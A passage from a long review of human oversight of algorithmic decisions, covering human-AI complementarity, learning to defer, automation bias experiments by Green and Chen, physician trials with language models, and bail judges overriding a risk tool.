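The left side of the condition is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 and the right side is 0.175, so the combined error is 0.05 lower than the algorithm's. If the parties' strengths differ less, the same weights may not be enough. With errors of 1.00 and 0.50 for the doctor and 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm, the averages are unchanged, but the combined error is 0.53. If the doctor instead gives her own view a weight of 0.9 on the first kind and 0.1 on the second, the error is 0.79, which is worse than either party alone.

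The person and the algorithm don't need opposite strengths. Both may do worse on blurred scans, as long as blurring affects one much more than the other.

In the same example, the average error for patients with the second kind of record rises from 0.35 to 0.46. With perfect weights, these patients would at least be no worse off. Donahue and colleagues prove that a combination that beats both the human and the algorithm cannot improve on the unaided human for every kind of case. It could do that only if the algorithm were better than the human on every kind, and then the combination could not beat the algorithm. If the kinds of case correspond to ethnic groups, a hospital could reach complementarity while one group gets worse decisions than before.

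The model assumes that, on each kind of case, the combined error lies between the person's error and the algorithm's. It does not cover collection A, where the truth could be found from the joint records in cases that both parties got wrong.

### Learning to defer

A designer who doesn't trust people to choose the weights can have a program send each case to either the person or the algorithm. In learning to defer, the program uses past cases to learn where each tends to be right. The forum that passed doubtful messages to moderators also divided its cases between the two.

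Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The human errs on 5% of easy cases and 35% of hard ones, while the algorithm errs on 15% of both. Overall, the human errs on 20% of cases and the algorithm on 15%. A perfect router sends the easy cases to the human and the hard ones to the algorithm, which reduces the error rate to 10%.

If the router sorts each kind of case correctly with probability q, the error rate is

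½[5q + 15(1 − q)] + ½[15q + 35(1 − q)] = 25 − 15q percent.

The combined error rate is below the algorithm's 15% only if q is greater than two-thirds. With a router that is right 80% of the time, the combined error rate is 13%. With one that guesses, it is 17.5%, which is worse than using the algorithm alone.

Sending a hard case to the human adds 20 points of error, whereas sending an easy case to the algorithm adds only 10. A cautious router that gives the human 30% of the easy cases and 5% of the hard ones has an error rate of 14%. This is lower than the algorithm's error rate, even though the router sorts only 62.5% of cases correctly, because it rarely sends a hard case to the human.

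These calculations assume that the human's error rates stay the same once the router is in use. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) criticises standard methods of learning to defer for making this assumption. A caseworker who now receives only selected files may get better at them with practice, or lose her sense of what an ordinary file looks like, and the router would then need new records.

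### Testing whether the human knows something extra

Before combining its doctors' judgments with an algorithm's, a hospital can test whether the doctors know anything useful that the records leave out. Comparing the doctors' accuracy with the algorithm's doesn't answer this, because a doctor may notice an important symptom missing from the records and still make more mistakes overall.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, propose a test of whether an expert's predictions add anything to the recorded facts. If they add nothing, the predictions and the outcomes are independent once the recorded facts are known. The researchers pair patients with the same recorded facts and swap the doctors' decisions within some of the pairs. Suppose doctors admitted one of two apparently identical patients and discharged the other, and only the admitted patient turned out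 to need hospital care. Swapping the decisions would create two errors. If the doctors were using only the recorded facts, swaps would remove errors as often as they created them.

The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with gastrointestinal bleeding. A standard risk score uses nine facts about each patient, including blood pressure and pulse, but not whether the patient takes blood thinners. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts, 42 swaps would have created errors and 2 would have removed them. If the doctors had known nothing beyond these facts, a split that uneven would have been about as likely as 42 heads in 44 coin tosses.

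Measured by overall accuracy, the doctors did worse than the score.

| Who to admit | Share admitted | Accuracy | Share of patients needing care who were admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Patients with a score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Patients with a score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors' low accuracy partly reflects caution. They would rather admit a patient unnecessarily than send home someone who might die. The most accurate cut-off misses 27% of those who need care. The cut-off of 1 is a closer comparison, and it suggests that a hospital could admit fewer patients with little added risk to patients.

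The test detects extra information but doesn't measure how valuable it is. In the 1,000 pairs, the doctors made about 40 fewer mistakes among 2,000 patients than if a coin toss had decided which patient in each pair got which decision, a gain of two percentage points. The hospital also can't use the result to decide which of the doctors' overrides to accept. A program given data on blood thinners might capture some of the same information. The test works best when few facts are recorded about each patient, because hardly any two patients match on hundreds of facts.

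### The 2024 meta-analysis

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that, on average, combinations of a human and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The effect sizes are Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A negative figure means that the combination did worse.

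| Results included | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |

The third row covers an agency that adopts an algorithm because it outperforms the staff. In that situation, people working with the AI did worse on average than the AI alone, but they also gained the most from it, doing 0.74 standard deviations better than they had alone. A court that has to keep its judges could therefore gain a good deal from such a tool, but the judges would probably not improve on the tool's own results.

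Vaccaro and colleagues left out each experiment in turn and always found a loss, of between 0.19 and 0.28, so no single experiment explains the overall loss. They found no sign that selective publication had affected the loss, but they did find signs that it had affected the gain over humans alone, so the average gain of 0.64 may be too high.

However, the average is a poor guide to any single system, because about 98% of the variation in the results reflects differences between the experiments rather than chance. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* reports that the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 30% of cases. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average. Only three experiments divided the work between human and AI in advance, too few to show whether that helps.

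*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) gives a less pessimistic reading of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. Only 10 of them had told participants the right answers as they went along. The others gave people little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. With explanations but no feedback, human–AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the credible interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the experiments varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between them could explain the result. A parole board that learns the outcome of a decision years later, if at all, is also more like the experiments without feedback.

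### Whether people still add anything to stronger models

The meta-analysis covers studies only up to mid-2023, but the later one on generative AI also found that combinations did worse on average than the better party alone. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 have since tested routing with language models. In each, several people answered every question and the researchers used their most common answer. Perfect routing means choosing the right answer whenever either party had it.

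| | AI alone | People alone | Routing by confidence | Perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 87.7% | 80.6% | 89.3% | not given |
| Xu and colleagues | 68.9% | 49.9% | 69.3% | about 78% |
| Shi and colleagues | 65.3% | 62.5% | 0.3 points below the better party, on average | 78.0% |

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, had people and an AI check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model for factual errors. They sent people the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, and people judged 71.3% of these correctly, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Giving these people search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised the overall accuracy to 91.3%. The researchers picked the confidence cut-off using the same sentences, which inflates the result a little, but combining people with the AI beat the AI alone at a range of cut-offs. Jain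 and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because the benefit of the extra evidence disappeared as people became more practised.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared lay people with GPT-5-mini on questions that ranged from graduate science to spotting deception. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions. Using the model's confidence to route questions between them captured little of this advantage, because that confidence was a poor guide to the model's mistakes. On the deception tasks, it distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. The 0.4-point gain from routing could also be due to chance, since the researchers estimate that their study had only about a 5% probability of detecting an effect that small.

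In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, for example deciding whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. People and the AI did about equally well overall but made different mistakes. People were right and Anthropic's Sonnet model wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. People's errors overlapped less with a model's errors than another model's did, so a person was potentially more useful than another AI as a second opinion.

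The researchers could not turn this potential into accuracy. They tried 260 set-ups, and even when they chose the best routing rule for each after seeing the test results, the average fell slightly short of the better party. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 73% of the time, which was not enough to route well. AI assistance reduced the potential further. People who saw three suggested answers from Sonnet were right on 20.6% of the items it had got wrong, against 36.7% for people without help. The researchers did not assign people to these conditions at random, so some of the difference may have other causes.

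Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, to leave room for improvement. People can add less on tasks where models do better. If a model errs on 5% of cases and people are right about 37% of those, perfect routing raises accuracy by less than two percentage points.

Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical model. If algorithms keep improving and people keep double-counting evidence they share with the algorithm, the algorithm alone eventually does best. That point would come later if people learned to use the algorithm better.

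The participants in these three studies had no private information about the people their decisions would affect, and such information is the main reason for keeping a human. Doctors often have it, as with the emergency patients, although Amin and colleagues cite a radiology experiment in which AI predictions made diagnoses worse in some conditions. The studies therefore give good reason to doubt that a layperson will improve on a strong model when both see the same material, but they provide much less evidence about a caseworker who has interviewed the claimant.

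### The data that would settle the matter

For a particular system, the matter is mostly one of keeping the right records. For each case in a representative sample, an agency needs

- the decision the human would have made alone,
- the algorithm's recommendation,
- the human's decision after seeing the recommendation,
- what turned out to be true,
- the kind of case and the group the person belongs to.

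Agencies seldom know what an official would have decided without a recommendation, because she can't forget it once she has seen it. They can ask her to record a decision beforehand, but this may change how she uses the advice. They can also withhold the recommendation in randomly chosen cases, but a different official would then have to decide the same cases with it so that the agency could compare the two decisions.

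The agency should first calculate the share of cases where only the human is right, which Shi and colleagues call the "opportunity", and the share where only the algorithm is right, which they call the "risk". Perfect routing can improve on the better party by the smaller of the two shares, which was 12.7 points in their study. If either share is close to zero, the agency can stop there, because no router will achieve much. If both are large, it can fit a combination rule to half the records and test it on the other half. It should do this for each group separately, since results may improve overall but worsen for some groups.

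Small gains take many cases to confirm. Suppose that in every 100 cases, a combination corrects 6 of the algorithm's mistakes and introduces 4 new ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting this two-percentage-point gain, an agency needs about 2,000 cases with known outcomes. It would also have to repeat the test after replacing the model or changing how staff work, because either could alter which errors the person and the algorithm share.

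Courts face a harder problem, because they learn the outcome only for the defendants they release. If judges detain mainly the people they privately think dangerous, the released defendants are a misleading sample, and adding more of them does not fix it. Alur and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because patients wrongly sent home would often return to the hospital.

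## Do people use advice in the way that oversight assumes?

Combining a person with an algorithm depends on somebody knowing when each is likely to be right. Oversight policies mostly leave this judgment to the person. They assume that officials will follow good recommendations and override bad ones, or at least that their overrides will do more good than harm.

An official can rely on an algorithm too much or too little. Automation bias is over-reliance on an automated system. According to Green and Chen, it causes people to miss the system's mistakes or to follow it without considering information that contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is a tendency to tolerate an algorithm's mistakes less than a person's, which can lead people to ignore good advice. The same official can show both tendencies in different cases. Her average level of trust may then look sensible even though she would do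 better by following every recommendation.

### How Green and Chen measured their three principles

The three principles that Green and Chen proposed in 2019 concern accuracy, reliability and fairness. To test them, the researchers asked people to predict how likely an event was, in steps of 10%, and gave each answer a Brier score:

score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a participant puts a defendant's risk of breaking the terms of his release at 30%. She scores 0.91 if he keeps to them and 0.51 if he breaks them. An answer of 50% scores 0.75 whatever happens.

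For accuracy, Green and Chen express the improvement that advice brings as a share of the distance between unaided people and the algorithm:

gain = (advised score − unaided score) / (algorithm's score − unaided score)

A gain of 0 means the advice did not help, and a gain of 1 means people did as well as the algorithm.

For reliability, the researchers asked participants in a closing survey about their own performance and the algorithm's, and compared the answers with the actual scores. They also checked whether the algorithm influenced people more where it predicted better. For a given case, let p be the advised person's prediction, b the average prediction of people without advice, and r the algorithm's prediction. Then

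influence = (p − b) / (r − b).

If unaided people put a defendant's risk at 30%, the algorithm says 50% and an advised participant says 40%, the influence is 0.5.

To assess fairness, the researchers compared how much the algorithm influenced predictions about black and white defendants. They also compared how far, and in which direction, people departed from its estimate.

### The 2019 experiment

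Green and Chen recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. There were 1,156 in a pretrial setting and 732 in a loans setting, and each read short profiles of 40 real people. They predicted whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested before trial, or whether a borrower would default. The researchers knew what had happened in every case. They built their own algorithms, about as accurate as the risk tools in use, and assigned each participant at random to one of six conditions:

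1. The profile alone.
2. The profile with the algorithm's prediction.
3. The same, with the algorithm's prediction already filled in as the answer, which participants could change.
4. The profile alone, then the algorithm's prediction and a chance to revise.
5. The algorithm's prediction with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it.
6. The algorithm's prediction, and after each answer, what had really happened.

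| | Pretrial score | Gain | Loans score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.750 | 0 | 0.757 | 0 |
| Advice with feedback on outcomes | 0.751 | 0.01 | 0.779 | 0.33 |
| Advice | 0.774 | 0.46 | 0.802 | 0.68 |
| Judging first, then advice | 0.782 | 0.60 | 0.813 | 0.82 |
| Algorithm alone | 0.803 | 1 | 0.823 | 1 |

Filling in the answer and adding explanations made no significant difference compared with plain advice. The gap between the best and worst ways of presenting the advice was as large as the effect of improving the algorithm by 3% to 4%.

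The scores also suggest that participants knew little to begin with. In the pretrial sample, 32% of defendants broke the terms of their release. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.750, the same as the unaided group, and answering 30% every time would have scored about 0.781, almost the same as the group that judged first. Much of the benefit of advice may therefore have come from learning that most defendants were fairly low-risk, rather than learning which ones were.

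The results for participants who judged first fit this reading. In the pretrial setting, they scored 0.772 before they saw the algorithm's prediction for the case, while people who never saw any advice scored 0.750. About two thirds of their improvement was therefore already present in their first answers. Green and Chen conclude that seeing the algorithm's predictions for earlier cases had trained these participants.

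Feedback hurt because participants reacted to it by matching the algorithm less often and giving more extreme answers. After the first case, the share of pretrial participants who matched the algorithm's prediction fell from 43% to an average of 26%, and more of them gave extreme answers. Because a defendant either breaks the terms or doesn't, many participants seem to have concluded that their predictions should be 0% or 100%. If the true risk is 30%, an answer of 30% scores 0.79 on average, while 0% scores 0.70 and 100% scores 0.30. Feedback may work better in tasks like diagnosis, where it tells people the right answer, which would fit the more favourable results Berger and colleagues found among experiments with feedback.

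Participants did badly on reliability in every condition. Greater confidence was never associated with better predictions, and in two of the loan conditions it was associated with worse ones. Participants did not rate the algorithm higher when it had been more accurate on the cases they saw. Loans with explanations was the only one of the ten combinations of setting and type of advice in which they relied on the algorithm more when it predicted better. In three of the pretrial conditions, they relied on it less when it predicted better.

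The test was demanding because participants outside the feedback condition never learned any outcomes, so they had no direct evidence of how well the algorithm was doing. Even a sensible prediction of 30% gets a low score when the less likely event happens, which nobody could have foreseen. But an overseer has to recognise bad predictions without knowing the outcome, and these participants showed no sign of being able to do so.

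### What people did when they departed from the advice

People with advice did better than people without it but worse than the algorithm, so departing from its estimate made them less accurate on average. In both settings, participants tended to score higher in the conditions where they matched the algorithm more often, though in the loans setting this could be due to chance.

*Disparate Interactions* reports an earlier experiment by Green and Chen that shows the same thing in another way. Each of the 554 participants made 25 pretrial predictions, and 156 of those who received advice described how they had used the algorithm. The few who said they followed it completely scored 0.81, and the few who said they ignored it scored 0.77. Those who combined it with their own judgment scored 0.79, whether they started from the algorithm's figure or their own.

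The departures also differed by race. In the later experiment, Green and Chen looked at defendants whom the algorithm rated as riskier than unaided people did. With plain advice, the algorithm's influence was 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white ones. If unaided people rated a black defendant and a white defendant at 30%, and the algorithm rated both at 50%, advised participants would put the black defendant at 40% and the white one at about 32%.

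The direction of this difference is better established than its size. The influence formula divides by the distance between the algorithm's prediction and that of unaided people. It becomes unstable when that distance is small, and the researchers dropped cases where the distance was under 5 points. *Disparate Interactions* found much closer figures, 0.68 and 0.54, with the algorithm raising predictions by 7.7 points for black defendants and 6.4 points for white ones. It found no racial difference in the algorithm's influence for defendants whom the algorithm rated as less risky than unaided people did.

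Participants in the earlier experiment also went above the algorithm's figure in 30% of their predictions about black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants, and below it in 29% and 37%, respectively. Race did not predict these departures once Green and Chen controlled for the defendant's record. Participants tended to add risk for earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates, which the algorithm had already counted and which were more common among the black defendants. People can therefore widen a disparity by counting evidence twice, without treating anyone differently because of race. But even after controlling for the record, race did predict how strongly the algorithm's higher figures influenced participants.

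This is a form of selective compliance. The algorithm did not use race at all, but participants saw each defendant's race in the profile.

Judging first reduced the racial difference in influence from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of this reduction may come from how Green and Chen measured influence. For participants who judged first, they compared each final answer with the same person's first answer, so they would have missed any bias already in the first answer. A second measure avoids this problem. With plain advice, participants' average departure from the algorithm's figure was 2.3 percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, and judging first cut that difference to 0.6 points.

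### When a score changes the aim as well as the estimate

A judge deciding on bail estimates a defendant's risk and then weighs it against his liberty and the harm jail would do to his family. Supporters of risk scores assume that a score improves the estimate and does not change how the judge weighs risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) tested this assumption with 2,140 lay participants.

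About a quarter of the participants predicted risk, and the rest decided whether to release or detain a defendant or whether to approve or reject a government loan for home improvements. Some in each group saw a risk score and some did not. The researchers used the predictors' average to estimate what the decision-makers believed about each case, because asking them directly would have drawn their attention to risk, which was the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

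In the loans setting, seeing the score lowered people's average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%. In the researchers' simulation, rejections would have fallen from 22% to 15% if people had weighed risk as they did without the score. When the simulation used the weighing observed in people who saw the score, the rejection rate was 23%. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had a 9% chance of rejection by someone who had not seen a score and a 19% chance by someone who had.

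In the pretrial setting, the score made decisions depend more strongly on risk. A defendant with a perceived risk of 30% became 6.3 percentage points less likely to be in jail before trial, and one with a perceived risk of 60% became 8.7 points more likely. This change reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between the groups grew by 1.9 points.

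Participants did not seem to notice that they had changed. Those who had seen a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

The argument from extra information depends on the decision-maker's aim staying fixed, but here the advice appears to have changed it. Whether the new aim is worse depends on one's values, since both groups of defendants faced less detention on average. Green and Chen object that public policy would shift without anyone debating the change.

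Differences in pay could also explain the loans result. The researchers paid predictors for accuracy but decision-makers a flat fee, so the decision-makers may have given the score less attention. If they ignored it, rejections would have stayed about the same, as they did, and the decision-makers would have appeared more risk-averse than they were. The pretrial result is harder to explain this way, because there the score made decisions follow the estimates more closely.

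### Whether the results apply to officials

Green and Chen accept that they cannot assume judges or loan officers would behave like their participants, and there are four main reasons to doubt it.

The participants were lay people, but professional training does not necessarily help. *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges’ Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* reports a controlled experiment with 340 judges. According to Green and Chen, the risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one.

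The participants also had little to gain by being accurate, and their answers would not send anyone to jail. In the 2019 experiment, someone who copied the algorithm in all 40 pretrial cases could expect to earn about 11 cents more than someone without advice.

The third reason, which matters most for the dispute over oversight, is that the participants had no private information to contribute. They saw the facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender in the pretrial setting, so copying its advice was close to the best they could do. The experiments can therefore show that people depart from advice without good reason, but not what people do when they have a good reason to depart from it.

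Finally, the algorithm gave a single percentage, sometimes with a list of factors. Language models now give reasons for their answers and can include sources. These reasons and sources might help a reader find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

### Experiments with physicians

Medical researchers have since tested professionals, mostly on written cases with known answers. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* also reviews two later trials, in which physicians did better with a model than without one, but not clearly better than the model alone.

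*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture of how physicians use such advice. In the study, 46 physicians who treat skin conditions each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They gave an initial answer, then saw a language model's answer and the medical texts it cited, rated whether each text supported that answer, and could revise their own. The following totals are derived from the published counts.

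| | Right, out of 736 answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 521 | 70.8% |
| Physicians after seeing the tool's answer | 608 | 82.6% |
| Tool alone | 644 | 87.5% |
| Physician's first answer or tool's answer right | 692 | 94.0% |

This repeats the pattern among Green and Chen's lay participants. In 98 cases, the physicians' final answer differed from the tool's and one of the two was right. The physicians were right in only 31 of these cases. Departing from the advice therefore lowered accuracy overall, even though the physicians had years of training and some opportunity to contribute knowledge that the tool lacked.

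However, the physicians did not simply defer to the tool. When they were wrong at first and the tool was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time. When they were right at first and the tool was wrong, they kept their answer 65% of the time. They lost more right answers by ignoring good advice (61) than by following bad advice (17).

With these habits, the value of advice depends heavily on how often it is wrong. Suppose that a physician is right in a share h of cases and the tool in a share t, and that their errors are independent. The advice then helps if

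0.64 × (1 − h) × t > 0.35 × h × (1 − t).

To help a physician who is right 70% of the time, the tool must be right in more than about 56% of cases. That threshold rises to about 83% for a physician who is right 90% of the time. The same tool could therefore help a hospital's junior doctors and harm its specialists, even if both groups respond to advice in the same way.

Several experiments have deliberately included wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

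*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found a weaker effect among pathology experts, who judged whether the percentage of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they changed from a right answer to a wrong one 38 times and from wrong to right 29 times. Time pressure did not make the right-to-wrong changes more frequent, but it appeared to make the errors larger.

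*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real clinics, found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot wholesale. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. This doesn't show whether physicians rejected the chatbot's mistakes, because the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored its good suggestions.

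### Explanations, judging first and training

Explanations should help an overseer if they let her check the reasoning. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the cited texts gave useful information about whether the tool was right. It was right on 93% of the questions where most physicians judged that at least one text supported its answer, and on 66% of the others. Green and Chen's participants found no comparable clue to the algorithm's accuracy.

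But the same clue misled physicians when the tool was wrong.

| | No text seemed to support the tool | At least one text seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, tool right: adopted the right answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
| Physician right, tool wrong: kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Chanda and colleagues suggest that a text can be about the right disease or drug but lack the evidence needed to settle the question. The bottom row covers only 48 answers, so its percentages are imprecise. The physicians also rated the texts after seeing the tool's answer, so some may have seen support in a text because the answer had already persuaded them.

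*AI Consilium* cites two other studies with similar findings. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses shown, although the explanations contained errors. Together with Green and Chen's results, these studies give little reason to expect an explanation to act as a safeguard unless it helps people tell right advice from wrong.

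The evidence for having people judge before they see advice has weakened since 2019. *From Tool to Teammate* randomly assigned clinicians to consult an AI before or after forming their own view. Those who consulted the AI first beat clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 percentage points, and those who judged first beat them by 6.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The physicians who gave up right answers in the study by Chanda and colleagues had judged first, as had the pathology experts.

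An agency may still have good reason to ask for a first judgment, because doing so reduced racial differences in Green and Chen's experiment. These diagnostic trials were not designed to test that benefit. But asking an official for a risk estimate could also make her give risk more weight, which is the problem that led Green and Chen to separate predictors from decision-makers.

Physicians may benefit more from language models when they have been trained in AI, according to work cited in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. It is less clear that training protects them from wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician diagnosed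 six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six suggestions.

Physicians who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. The flawed group did worse even though consulting ChatGPT was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants chose to do so. Because all participants were trained and all had some form of the advice, the trial cannot show whether training reduced the harm or whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have with none.

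Information about the particular case may reduce over-reliance more than general warnings do. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which were seriously wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green signal for each suggestion, based on ratings by three models from different developers. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others, although the confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9.

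The help addresses the first condition of the argument from extra information, that the decision-maker knows how reliable a recommendation is. It also moves part of the oversight from the physician to other models. If those models tend to miss the same errors as the first, the signal could be green when the suggestion is wrong, and physicians would have even less reason to question it.

### A study that could settle the dispute

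These experiments make it hard to assume that people can generally recognise wrong advice. They don't show whether people can do so when they have information that the tool lacks. A decisive study would have to give participants that information and to control which decisions it is relevant to.

Suppose a benefits agency has past claims for which it has since established the right outcomes. Researchers could randomly assign its caseworkers to decide these claims using a tool's recommendation, a recording of the interview with the claimant, or both, and compare all three groups with the tool alone. Some recordings would contain a fact that is missing from the file and makes the recommendation wrong. Others would contain details that make the claimant seem sympathetic or suspicious but do not affect the right decision.

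Chanda and colleagues propose that such a study should also vary whether the recommendation is right separately from the quality of the evidence shown with it. Researchers could then find out whether evidence that seems to support a wrong answer causes people to accept it. To test the fairness principle as well, they would have to present the same file with claimants from different groups.

The study would need to be much larger than the existing ones, because the most important cases are rare. In Chanda and colleagues' study, 48 of 736 answers, or 6.5%, came from a physician who was right when the tool was wrong. Suppose a new way of presenting advice raised the share who keep their right answer in such cases from 65% to 80%. Detecting that reliably would take about 135 such cases with the old presentation and 135 with the new one. That means roughly 4,100 answers in all, or about 260 physicians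 giving 16 answers each, and more if one physician's answers resemble each other. Researchers can reduce the number by planting errors in the advice, but people who notice that half of it is wrong may become more suspicious than they would be at work.

Green and Chen recommend studying lay people first, then professionals in a laboratory, and then professionals at work. The last stage is necessary because caseworkers in an experiment do not face a backlog, a supervisor or an appeal by the claimant.

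Caseworkers would provide the safeguard that oversight laws assume if they departed from the tool's recommendation mainly when the recording gave them good reason to, and if they made better decisions than the tool alone. If the irrelevant details led them to depart from it about as often as good reasons did, giving them the final say would add errors, even though they had information the tool lacked.

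## What happened when judges, doctors and caseworkers had the final say

Unlike the lay participants in Green and Chen's experiments, judges, doctors and caseworkers often know more about a case than the algorithm does. They also often override its advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers a bail court whose judges overrode the recommendation in 18% of cases.

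An override can have three explanations:

- *Private information.* The judge knows something relevant that the algorithm doesn't, such as a defendant's place on a treatment programme.
- *Error.* She misjudges the risk, perhaps because she gives too much weight to a fact or reacts to something irrelevant.
- *Different aims.* She agrees with the algorithm about the risk but wants something besides low risk, such as mercy for the young.

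Oversight laws rely on the first explanation, while critics such as Green suspect the second. The third is the hardest to assess, because an override that serves another aim can look just like an error. Suppose a court can release 50 of 100 defendants. Half of the defendants are young and have a 40% risk of reoffending, and the other half are older and have a 20% risk. An algorithm that minimises reoffending releases the 50 older defendants, and 10 of them reoffend. A judge who thinks jail does more harm to young people releases 25 from each group, and 15 reoffend. Her decisions no longer meet the algorithm's error limit, but they keep 25 young people out of jail. Whether that is worth five more reoffenders depends on values that an accuracy figure doesn't measure.

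### Outcomes that only released defendants reveal

Comparisons between a judge and an algorithm run into the missing data problem mentioned earlier, since courts see only how released defendants behave.

In the court that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges released 54% of the defendants the tool had recommended detaining. Those released were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, than defendants whom judges released in line with the tool's advice. This difference doesn't establish whether the overrides were mistakes, because the judges may have picked out the safest of the high-scoring defendants, and nobody knows how the other 46% would have behaved if released.

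The same gap in the data affects the algorithm's guarantee, because developers can measure error rates only on people whose behaviour they could observe. If judges have released only the safest high-scoring members of one group, that group's high scores will look like false alarms more often than they are.

If a court gives judges an algorithm's score in randomly chosen cases, researchers can measure the score's effect by comparing total misconduct in cases with and without it. They don't need to know what detained defendants would have done if released. They do need to know this to compare judges with the algorithm itself, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges detained. Angelova and colleagues considered two extreme assumptions, that every detained defendant would have behaved well and that every one would have offended. Between these extremes, the share of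 judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

They narrowed the range by using the fact that judges in this court work in shifts, so it is more or less a matter of chance whether a defendant comes before a strict judge or a lenient one. The method works as follows, with invented figures:

1. Take all the defendants who score at or below some cut-off, say 80% of the total.
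2. Among these defendants, judges who release 85% see a misconduct rate of 13%, and judges who release 95% see a rate of 15%. Extending the line to a judge who releases all of them gives 16%.
3. An algorithm that released exactly these defendants would therefore release 80% of everyone, with a misconduct rate of 16%.
4. A judge also releases 80% of everyone, but chooses them herself, and her misconduct rate is 18%. Her choices have cost two percentage points.

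Comparing the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate matters because otherwise a strict judge would look skilful just for releasing few people. If she uses the algorithm's ranking and only sets a different cutoff, the method shows no difference between them. The method's weak point is the extended line in the second step. In this court the line did not have to extend far, since many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, and other ways of drawing it gave similar results.

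### The judges who beat the algorithm, and those who did not

Angelova and colleagues applied this method to 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants. Judges overrode it in more than half of those cases and in 12% of the others.

On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. Since judges released 83% of defendants, that is roughly 750 more people who missed court or were rearrested. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% were both fairer and more accurate than the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) report the same split in the version published in the *Review of Economic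 Studies*.

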